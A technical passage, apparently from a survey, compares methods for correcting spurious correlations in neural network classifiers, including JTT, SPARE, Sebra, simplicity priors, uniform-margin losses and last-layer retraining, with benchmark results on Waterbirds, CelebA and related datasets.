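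The aligned waterbirds are probably in the error set because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, and the early model is biased towards the more common label. They also contribute to the repair, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group barely changed the accuracy (86.0%). The repair therefore depends on the error set's mix of groups, and some of JTT's benefit comes from correcting a label imbalance that has little to do with learning order.

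The stopping time matters too. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Recomputing the error set too often during the second round also lowered worst-group accuracy, which was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50. These results would be consistent with only the early model's errors reflecting the spurious feature, though the JTT paper leaves the explanation open.

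Yang and colleagues identify likely counterexamples without using the network's errors. Their method, SPARE, trains a network for an epoch or two and then clusters the examples of each class by the network's output. It retrains while sampling more often from the small clusters, which should hold the counterexamples. SPARE's worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, against 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT in the same comparison.

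That comparison also includes a harder Colored MNIST, with five classes and 99.5% aligned data, on which LfF's worst-group accuracy was 0.0%. Nam and colleagues reported 63.4% at the same aligned share, but that was an average over balanced data from a ten-class version, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, LfF's average on the five-class version was only 25.0%, barely above the 20.1% for ordinary training, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the set-up.

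SPARE can also look for spurious features that nobody has named. On a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Yang and colleagues inspected the clusters from a few early epochs and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. For frogs without their usual background, SPARE raised accuracy from 80.8% to 92.3%. JTT did equally well on the frogs but lowered accuracy on the corresponding insects from 91.7% to 75.0%.

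### When the two features are similarly hard

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built data in which they could control how hard each feature is to learn. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. One block of the string determines the intended feature and another determines the spurious one, and the two features agree on a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

Qiu and colleagues compared two kinds of feature. A *parity* is the product of all the digits in a block. Changing any digit flips the answer, so a network gains nothing from learning part of the block. A *staircase* depends on the sign of $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$, and a network can learn it one term at a time. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a network given a 4-digit parity as the spurious feature and a 10-digit parity as the intended one learned the spurious feature fully before it started learning the intended one.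 With staircases of 7 and 14 digits, it learned both at once. They argue that staircases are closer to real data, in which simple patterns also help a network learn more complex ones.

They then measured how well JTT and SPARE identified the counterexamples using the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both the inferred set and the true set divided by the number in at least one of them. The invented error set above would score 40/80, or 0.5. Both methods found the counterexamples on the parity data, but the score never reached 0.5 on the staircase data or on images that pair a vehicle with a fairly difficult second picture.

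A low score does not necessarily mean that the repair will fail, since the group shares above imply a score of only about 0.3 for JTT's error set on Waterbirds. It matters more that worst-group accuracy did not improve after retraining on the inferred groups. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks favour these methods because the benchmarks' spurious features are much simpler than the intended ones.

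Their theory also explains why a spurious feature does harm even if the network could eventually learn the intended one. Suppose part of the network already makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, giving its answer a probability of $\lambda$. On aligned examples, a share $\lambda$ of the data, the remaining error is only $1-\lambda$. On counterexamples, a share $1-\lambda$, it is $\lambda$. The signal left for learning the intended feature is therefore proportional to $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, against ½ when the features are uncorrelated, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of

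$$4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the factor is 0.19. In the invented JTT example, reweighting lowers the aligned share from 95% to about 65%, which raises the factor to about 0.91. On this account, finding the counterexamples helps because it restores most of the lost gradient.

Learning the intended feature later doesn't erase the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons handled the two features, and that when the correlation was strong, the spurious group persisted after the network had learned the intended feature well. With $\lambda$ around 0.6, it gradually faded. If $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ measure how strongly the output depends on the intended and spurious features, the average loss is

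$$-\lambda \log \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s),$$

where $\phi$ converts a score into a probability. The best value of $\gamma_s$ reaches zero only as $\gamma_c$ becomes infinite. Any network that stops training after a finite time still gains from keeping some reliance on the spurious feature, so "learned first" doesn't mean "replaced later".

### When the spurious feature is rare

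*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) studies a cue that is much rarer than those in the usual benchmarks. A gender classifier was trained on CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, and it became much worse at recognizing women with glasses. Accuracy in the first epochs did not separate the images with glasses from those without, even when half of the men wore them. This contradicts the conditional version of the assumption, because the spurious feature was harmful but could not be detected from the learning order. The training set also contained no women with glasses, so an error set could not include any.

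Mulchandani and Kim traced the harm to a small number of images. They drew a line through 100 training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs, and counted how often the network misclassified test images of another class as the first class when they had the same line. The network relied heavily on the line when the objects in the 100 training images were hard to recognize, but hardly used it when they were easy to recognize. Their repair removes a small part of the training data that contains such hard-to-recognize images.

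This is a problem for any method that upweights difficult examples. An image with a hard-to-recognize object and a faint spurious cue may well end up in the error set, and giving it 20 times the weight could strengthen the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi raise a related objection to single difficulty scores, which can be high for a common bird just because its background is unusual. They instead score the two features separately, with one network that amplifies the early preference and another that learns what remains, but they still use the learning order to tell the features apart.

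Kuang and colleagues found that LfF can be less accurate than ordinary training when the spurious correlation is weak and rare. On a version of Colored MNIST with such a correlation, average accuracy fell from 91.7% under ordinary training to 69.7% under LfF. With no spurious correlation, it fell from 94.1% to 70.2%.

The cause is the examples without any spurious cue, which are the majority in such data. The supposedly biased network has to learn the intended feature to classify them, and its loss on them soon becomes low. LfF then gives them a low weight, so the second network learns little from the examples most useful for learning the intended feature. JTT also had trouble in Kuang and colleagues' test on MultiNLI, where its worst-group accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training. The original JTT paper had reported a gain on that dataset.

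Their remedy is to destroy the intended feature while training the biased network. Cutting images into patches and shuffling the patches makes shapes unrecognizable but leaves colours intact. With this change, LfF scored 91.1% on the weakly correlated data and 93.2% on the uncorrelated data, both close to ordinary training. But someone has to know that shape is the intended feature, so the remedy depends on human judgement about which feature is relevant, as well as on the assumption about learning order.

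### When there are several spurious features

In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) usually match the label. Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy JTT lost when these cues did not match. When the first model stopped after one epoch, JTT lost 8.1 points with a mismatched background and 13.3 with a mismatched object. When it stopped after two, JTT lost 23.3 and 5.3 points respectively, so the extra epoch changed which spurious feature JTT repaired. With both cues mismatched, JTT lost at least 40 points after either one or two epochs, while SPARE lost 8.9.

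Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, tested the learning order on the same dataset. They assume that the harder an example is to learn, the fewer spurious features it has. To check whether this holds in ordinary training, they ranked the examples by the epoch in which the network became confident of the correct label, then compared this with a ranking by the known number and strength of the spurious features. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.12. The network learned the background first, but it learned the object beside the car at the same time as the car.

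The Sebra method forces the learning order that ordinary training fails to produce. In each epoch, it removes the examples that the network has learned and records their rank. It gives extra weight to the easiest of those that remain, so the network moves on to the next easiest feature. Removing learned examples raised tau from 0.12 to 0.79, and the weighting raised it to 0.85. Sebra then trains a final model to give similar representations to examples of the same class that have different ranks. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 33.2% to 73.8%, close to the 75.7% of worst-group training with group labels.

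This is good evidence that a network can be made to reveal several cues in order of difficulty, but Sebra still depends on the assumption. If the car's shape were easier to learn than the background, Sebra would presumably rank the examples by shape and train the final model to rely less on shape.

### Signs that the assumption is false

Someone using these methods on new data usually has no group labels, but can still record the loss on every training example and examine the error set.

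If the assumption holds, the loss on a minority of examples should rise before it falls. In a two-class task, it should rise above 0.69 while the loss on most other examples falls. If no such minority appears, early errors are unlikely to identify the counterexamples. The loss curves don't show whether this is because there is no harmful spurious feature, because the spurious feature is about as hard to learn as the intended one, or because it is rare, like the glasses in CelebA.

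A clear split in the loss curves can also be misleading. Nam and colleagues point out that networks also fit mislabelled examples late, after learning the common patterns. An error set full of wrong labels would therefore look promising, and JTT would then copy each mistake many times. Reading a few dozen errors is a quick way to check for this. The error set is also useless if the suspected cue is misleading about as often outside it as inside it. In the invented example, 57% of the error set are counterexamples, against about 1% of the other examples.

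A nearly empty error set is another warning sign. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) notes that methods based on errors fail when training accuracy approaches 100%, and that they can't repair a finished model unless someone kept its earlier versions. Stopping training earlier may produce more errors, but if the training set is fully confounded, none of them will be counterexamples to the spurious correlation.

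Counting the labels in the error set is also useful. On Waterbirds, waterbirds made up roughly 70% of the errors but 23% of the training images. When the labels are this skewed, it makes sense to balance them first and see which errors remain. Repeating the first round with a slightly different stopping time also helps. If the error set changes a lot, as it apparently did on UrbanCars, it probably reflects whichever cue the network was learning when training stopped.

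The last sign appears only after retraining, in the average accuracy on ordinary held-out data. Some loss is normal because the spurious feature helps on such data, and JTT's accuracy fell by about 4 points. A drop of more than 20 points, like LfF's on the uncorrelated digits, suggests that the reweighting has suppressed the examples the model needs to learn the intended feature.

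## Assuming that simplicity separates the two rules

A fully confounded training set has no counterexamples to reweight, so a repair method needs another basis for preferring one rule over the other, and the usual candidate is simplicity.

### A prior measured in bits

A simplicity prior halves a rule's weight for every extra bit needed to write the rule down:

$$P(h) \propto 2^{-L(h)},$$

where $L(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of rule $h$ in some fixed language. After the data $D$ come in, the odds between two rules are

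$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = 2^{\,L(h_2)-L(h_1)} \times \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} .$$

Suppose $h_1$ takes 40 bits to describe and $h_2$ takes 50. The prior odds are then $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of $h_1$. If both rules fit every training label equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a million more examples on which the rules agree leave the odds unchanged. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, each example on which the rules disagree and the label matches $h_2$ multiplies the odds in favour of $h_2$ by 9, so four such examples ($9^4 = 6{,}561$) are enough to reverse the preference.

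The prior therefore favours one rule even when the data are fully confounded, but which rule it favours depends on the language. In a language that needs 15 more bits to express $h_1$, the lengths are 55 and 50 bits, and the odds become 32 to 1 in favour of $h_2$. Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. That constant can easily exceed 15 bits, and examples on which the rules agree never reduce its effect.

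For a neural network, the description language is effectively the learner itself. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a rule's description length depends on the prior knowledge built into the learning algorithm. Pretraining shortens the description of rules that use structure the network has already learned, so the same two rules could rank differently in simplicity for a pretrained network and one trained from scratch.

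### Simplicity in opposite directions

Using this prior for repair assumes that the intended rule is simpler than the spurious one, but many debiasing methods assume the opposite. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) hypothesize in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that spurious features are simple. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, mention language researchers who argue that any simple correlation in a dataset is probably spurious. The two assumptions would therefore select different rules from the same biographies.

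Either rule can be the simpler one, depending on the task. The spurious rule is likely to be simpler when the task is complicated and the bias comes from one uniform cue, such as water behind a bird. Teney and colleagues add that harder tasks allow more patterns that are simpler than the intended one. But the intended rule may be simpler when the spurious information consists of many different cues. If every hospital leaves a different mark on its X-rays, a model has to memorize each mark and the disease rate that goes with it. The intended feature can also be a plain visual cue. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that colour or texture may matter more than shape for recognizing traffic signs.

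Marty and colleagues studied both cases with one formula. They treat a network as a compressor that looks for the model $p$ with the lowest total cost,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label with $p$ instead of the true probabilities. A complicated model $c$ overtakes a simple model $s$ when $N$ exceeds

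$$N^* = \frac{L(c) - L(s)}{D(s) - D(c)} .$$

If $c$ is 10 bits longer and saves 0.05 bits per example, the switch to $c$ happens at 200 examples. In a fully confounded training set, $c$ saves nothing, so the switch never happens.

The experiments testing this used a version of Colored MNIST with a third feature, a watermark in the last column of pixels. Colour was simpler than shape but usually less predictive. The watermarks were highly predictive, but using them meant memorizing a bank of arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one experiment and from shape to watermarks in the other. Across different noise levels and bank sizes, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

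More data of the same kind can remove a simple shortcut or introduce a complicated one. The evidence is strong for this task, but the task's features are unusually easy to separate. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that networks switch between rules gradually, and that their theory doesn't yet cover interacting features that are each partly predictive.

### Networks that ignore a better feature

Description length is hard to compute, so Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity geometrically, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A linear feature needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, on which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four, and a 7-slab feature needs six.

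Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then scrambled some of the features across examples and measured how well the networks' outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the result to 0.5, but scrambling all the complex features left it at 1, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on those alone.

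The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks classified them perfectly from the digit, and scrambling the photographs had no effect. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This holds even if the classes are much closer together on the linear feature than on the slab feature.

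Their most worrying experiment for repair used a simple feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy and 7-slab features that predicted it with 100% accuracy. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and scored 94–95% on test data. The networks' training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they had apparently memorized many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong instead of learning the 7-slab features.

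This result is awkward for the compression theory. The simple feature carried no information about 10% of the examples, so a slab feature would save 0.1 bits per example and should give a shorter total description once $N$ exceeds ten times its extra length in bits. Shah and colleagues had enough data for networks to learn the slabs on their own. Either the extra length was still too great, or these networks did not behave like ideal compressors.

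*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-vehicle images and finds that the top-ranked spectral components of trained networks generally respond to the vehicles. The bias may therefore be less absolute than it looked, since a network's output may ignore a feature that the network still represents. A later repair might be able to recover that feature.

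The bias also depends on design choices. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed only the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. With the standard choice, ReLU, a network trained on digit-and-photograph collages used only the digits. Activation functions learned for the purpose shifted its reliance towards either half. This comes close to demonstrating in practice what happens when the description language changes. However, they tuned each function on images in which only the chosen half predicted the label, so this repair used shifted data. With enough training, the networks also returned to relying mainly on simple features.

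Changing the optimizer, the procedure that updates a network's weights, can have a similar effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, which makes a network learn different features at more even rates, on recognizing handwritten digits in images that also contained a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also found that performance tends to be higher when the strength of the bias suits the task. These results are evidence against any general rule that more or less simplicity bias is better for repair.

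### A shortcut that is no simpler

Simplicity in Shah and colleagues' sense cannot explain every shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a task in which both features are linear and the intended one is always right. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the spurious feature $z$ equals $y$ in 90% of the training examples. The input is

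$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,],$$

with $B = 10$ and 298 values of random noise in $\delta$. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right. On test data in which $z$ equalled $y$ only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, although a model that used the second input alone would have made no mistakes.

The model does learn the spurious feature before the intended one here. Fazla and Hashemi's condition for this order is met, since $10 \times (2 \times 0.9 - 1) = 8$ exceeds 1, and they confirmed the condition on toy data of almost the same form. But the order of learning doesn't explain why the model still relied on the spurious feature after 50,000 passes through the data.

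Puli and colleagues' explanation is based on margins. An example's *margin* is $y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score. It is positive when the model is right, and larger when the model is more confident. When a linear model can separate the classes, ordinary training moves towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of only 0.1 on the first input, the shortcut, gives every aligned example a margin of 1, while the intended feature would need a weight of 1. The counterexamples then have a margin of −1, which the model corrects by memorizing their noise.

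They proved that, with high probability, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature when counterexamples make up less than a tenth of a large enough training set, there are enough noise inputs, and $B$ is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples, so large networks' capacity to memorize isn't the only cause.

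This preference depends on the units of the inputs. Dividing the first input by 10 loses no information but removes the preference between the two features. Similarly, changing the description language can reverse which rule a simplicity prior favors.

To remedy this, Puli and colleagues prefer *uniform margins*, meaning the same margin on every example. Leaving out the noise, let $w_z$ and $w_y$ be the weights on the first two inputs. An aligned example has margin $w_y + Bw_z$ and a counterexample has margin $w_y - Bw_z$, so the two are equal only if $w_z = 0$. They proved that when there are fewer inputs than examples, the only linear model with uniform positive margins uses the intended feature alone.

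The proof requires some examples where the shortcut $z$ differs from the label $y$. If $z$ always equals $y$, any weights with $w_y + Bw_z = b$ give every example a margin of $b$, including weights that use only the shortcut. The intended feature must also predict every label correctly. In Colored MNIST, shape predicts the wrong label for a quarter of the examples, so a model that uses only shape has negative margins on them.

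In practice, the method changes the loss so that very large margins cost more. One version, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared score:

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \lambda f(x)^2 .$$

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this one has a minimum at the same margin for every example, about 1.2 if $\lambda = 0.1$. Another version, σ-stitch, follows the ordinary loss up to a chosen margin and then rises.

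Puli and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy when the validation data did and did not have group labels.

| Dataset | Validation group labels | Ordinary training | JTT | Spectral decoupling | σ-stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 80.5% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.5% |
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3% | 76.7% |
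| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% | 66.0% |

The results without group labels are more impressive, since JTT did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. The comparison may be unfair to JTT, which scored 86.7% on Waterbirds in its original paper. Each figure is also an average of only two runs. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both keep margins from growing, and so have some of the same effect as their method.

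### Training models that must differ

Teney and colleagues' 2021 method does not assume that either rule is right. It trains several models on the same data and penalizes them for relying on the same features. Each model's *input gradient* records how its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The method minimizes

$$\sum_i R(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla g_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(x_k),$$

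where $R(g_i)$ is the training loss of model $g_i$ and the second term is large when two models respond to the same changes in example $x_k$. Ordinary training finds the simplest model, so a sufficiently varied collection should include more complex ones.

The images were collages of four tiles: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four tiles predicted the label in training, but only one did in each of the four test sets. All 32 ordinary models, trained from different starting points, used only the digit.

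The 2021 method found all four features but needed many models, because a model can satisfy the penalty by relying on a few isolated pixels. The 2022 method adds a second penalty for responding to changes that don't occur in natural images. It learns which changes are natural from unlabelled images. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
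|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 32 models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 2021 method, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| 2022 method with fine-tuning, 8 models | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Training with only that tile predictive (2022) | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

The 2022 method came close to the best achievable accuracy on every tile, but it used unlabelled images as well as the labelled training set. These images included the test collages, in which the tiles disagree, so the method works at level (b). The results in the table also depend on perfect selection, since the test labels were used to choose the best model.

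The gains were smaller on photographs. In a task where the background usually reveals what a person is doing, the 2021 method raised the best model's accuracy on new backgrounds from 64.9% to 67.1%. Averaging all the models instead of selecting one raised it from 63.1% to 66.1%. Teney and colleagues explain that the more complex models happened to be better on this dataset, and warn that the benefit is not universal.

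The 2022 method also improved tumour detection in tissue images from new hospitals, where its best model reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. The method retrained only the final classifier of a finished network, so the network had already computed useful features that its original classifier did not use. But the models that did best on one set of unseen hospitals were usually not the best on another, and accuracy on the training hospitals did not predict accuracy on either set. Choosing among the models required outside information, such as labels for 1% of the new images.

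### What complexity measurements can show

A practitioner with two candidate features can estimate how complex each one is for a given learner. Marty and colleagues use *prequential coding*, which measures how much a learner pays in extra errors before it has learned a rule:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) \big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the model trained on the examples before the $i$-th, and $p_N$ is the final model. If the average excess loss is 0.5 bits over the first 100 examples, 0.1 bits over the next 900 and zero after that, the rule takes 50 + 90 = 140 bits. Retraining at a few dataset sizes is enough for an estimate.

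The calculation needs a separate dataset for each feature, with everything else shuffled so that only that feature predicts the label. This is easy with collages, because the tiles can be swapped. With the biographies, someone would have to rewrite the text to separate gender from profession. That requires knowing both candidate features and creating the missing combinations.

Training a linear model on each feature separately is a check that takes less computation. On the digit-and-vehicle images, linear models score 99.9% using only the digits and 68.9% using only the vehicles. Teney and colleagues' 2025 study uses *total variation*, the total amount by which a model's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs, averaged over many pairs. Total variation is a property of a trained model, not of a feature, so comparing two features requires one model that relies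 on the first and another that relies on the second.

Measures of simplicity can disagree. Puli and colleagues' two features need the same number of straight pieces, but the max-margin solution strongly favours one of them. Measurements on a new network may also be wrong for a pretrained one, so simplicity should be measured on the network that will do the task.

Suppose every measure of simplicity agrees, and the gender rule takes 40 bits to describe and the profession rule 50. This is a good reason to expect a network to learn gender from the confounded biographies. But these lengths would be the same for a team that wanted a gender detector, so you can't tell from them which feature is intended.

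## Using a small balanced set or metadata

A few labelled counterexamples can show which feature is spurious when measurements of simplicity cannot. For example, ten male nurses and ten female professors, with their professions recorded, would show that the rule predicting profession from gender is wrong. A balanced set is a small amount of shifted data, because half of its examples are counterexamples, compared with 5% in the Waterbirds training set. Practitioners can tune on it or retrain part of a model on it.

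### Tuning with group labels

Average accuracy on ordinary held-out data is a poor way to choose JTT's two settings, which are when to stop training the early model and how much weight to give the examples it gets wrong. With a weight of 1, JTT is the same as ordinary training, which had a higher average accuracy on Waterbirds (97.3%) than JTT (93.3%), so choosing by average accuracy would select a weight of 1 and remove the repair.

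Worst-group accuracy is a better guide, but computing it requires group labels on the validation set. *Just Train Twice* measures how much these labels matter by tuning three methods with and without them. Besides JTT and LfF, it tests CVaR DRO, which trains at each step on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
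|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

With average tuning, all three did worse than ordinary training with worst-group tuning, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. Average tuning typically led to longer training and weaker penalties on large weights. If the first model trains for too long, it fits the counterexamples, which then drop out of JTT's error set.

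The paper also tuned JTT on smaller parts of the group-labelled validation set, again for these two datasets only.

| Part of the validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is only 119 images, so JTT can work with few group labels. But the size of the smallest group matters more than the total. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists 133 validation images in each of the smallest Waterbirds groups and 182 in the smallest CelebA group. A twentieth of those is about 7 and 9 images, so the 11-point fall on Waterbirds and the small rise on CelebA could both be largely due to chance.

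### How precisely a small group can be measured

If a model's accuracy on a group is $p$ and the group has $n$ validation examples, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If a model scores 80% on a group of 20 examples, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%. At that size, settings that score 80% and 85% differ by one correct prediction. The full Waterbirds validation set has 133 images in each of its smallest groups, which still leaves a margin of about 7 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 250 examples in the smallest group, and reducing it to 2 points requires about 1,500.

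Trying many settings makes this worse, because the best score is partly due to luck. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and make errors independently, the chance that at least one gets 19 or more of the 20 examples right is about one half. In practice the settings share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the best score is still likely to be too high.

Delzer and Bender tested repair methods with few counterexamples in the validation set, and found both model selection and tuning unreliable.

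### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled data should use it to find a better model instead of only tuning with it. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard its final linear layer. The remaining layers turn each input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and these layers stay fixed.
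3. Make a balanced set $B$ from held-out data by keeping every example in the smallest group and sampling the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new linear layer $w$ to the balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

For two classes, step 4 minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell\big(w \cdot \phi(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

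The second term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero. This lets the model drop irrelevant features, which is useful because the balanced set is small relative to the number of features. The only setting to tune is $\lambda$, which Kirichenko and colleagues chose using half of the validation data before refitting the layer on all of it.

Each balanced set has 532 images on Waterbirds (4 groups of 133), 728 images on CelebA (4 groups of 182) and 3,678 sentence pairs on MultiNLI (6 groups of 613). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

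| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Worst-group training with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched a method that needs a group label for every training example. Its average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than ordinary training's.

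The balanced set should contain examples the network has not trained on. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, and they give memorization as the reason. A network that has memorized an image of a waterbird on land already classifies it correctly, so refitting on that image does little to change how the network classifies new ones. When they plotted the features of Waterbirds images, the counterexamples were easier to separate from the aligned examples if the network had not seen them in training.

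Some methods work with an even smaller balanced set. The reweighting method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with about 60 reference examples. Wrong labels reduced its accuracy more than a small reference set did, from 90.9% to 82.5% when 30% of the reference labels were wrong.

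### Whether the network represents the intended feature

Refitting the last layer can help only if $\phi(x)$ already contains the intended feature in a form that a linear layer can use. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a fully confounded version of Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they put the same birds on a plain grey background. So the network had features for recognizing birds, but the background outweighed them.

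That network had been pretrained on ImageNet, where it could have learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on a five-class Colored MNIST. When the training set was fully confounded, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. So a balanced set can partly repair a network whose training set contained no counterexamples.

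On the digit-and-vehicle images, where the two objects differ extremely in complexity, refitting recovered the vehicles poorly when the digit predicted every label. It worked when 1% of the training images were counterexamples.

A control experiment makes the successes under full confounding harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digits alone, then refitted the last layer to classify the other half of the image. Accuracy was 92.5% when the other half was a second digit, 92.1% when it was clothing and 61.4% when it was a vehicle. For clothing and vehicles, networks trained on fully confounded pairs did no better than these controls. Those networks may have succeeded because features learned from one kind of image are often useful for another, not because they had learned the intended feature.

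Retraining the last layer also only modestly reduced ImageNet networks' preference for texture over shape. On images where the two conflict, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0% after the last layer was retrained on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Doing without group labels

Group labels are expensive, so several methods use substitutes. LaBonte and colleagues tried the simplest one, refitting the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each class. On average over four datasets, this reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of their version of DFR. When they instead split the training set in two, training on one part and refitting on the other, they beat ordinary class-balanced training on the full set by up to 17 points.

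This was surprising because both parts have the same severe group imbalance. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that refitting helps when the examples used for it have better group balance than the training data, and gives no improvement when the balance is the same. They had first suspected that refitting helps because the features of training examples collapse towards their class average while those of held-out examples do not, but their measurements didn't support this.

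Balancing the classes can incidentally improve the group balance. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA training images but 5.7% of the blond ones, so when half of the sample is blond, their share rises to 2.9%. The classes in MultiNLI are already equal, and class-balanced refitting scored 64.7% there, compared with 69.2% for class-balanced ordinary training.

Waterbirds is a misleading test for these methods. Each class in its validation set is split evenly between groups, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, as LaBonte and colleagues point out. The optimal-transport method scored 89.3% on Waterbirds without group labels, but it used this validation set.

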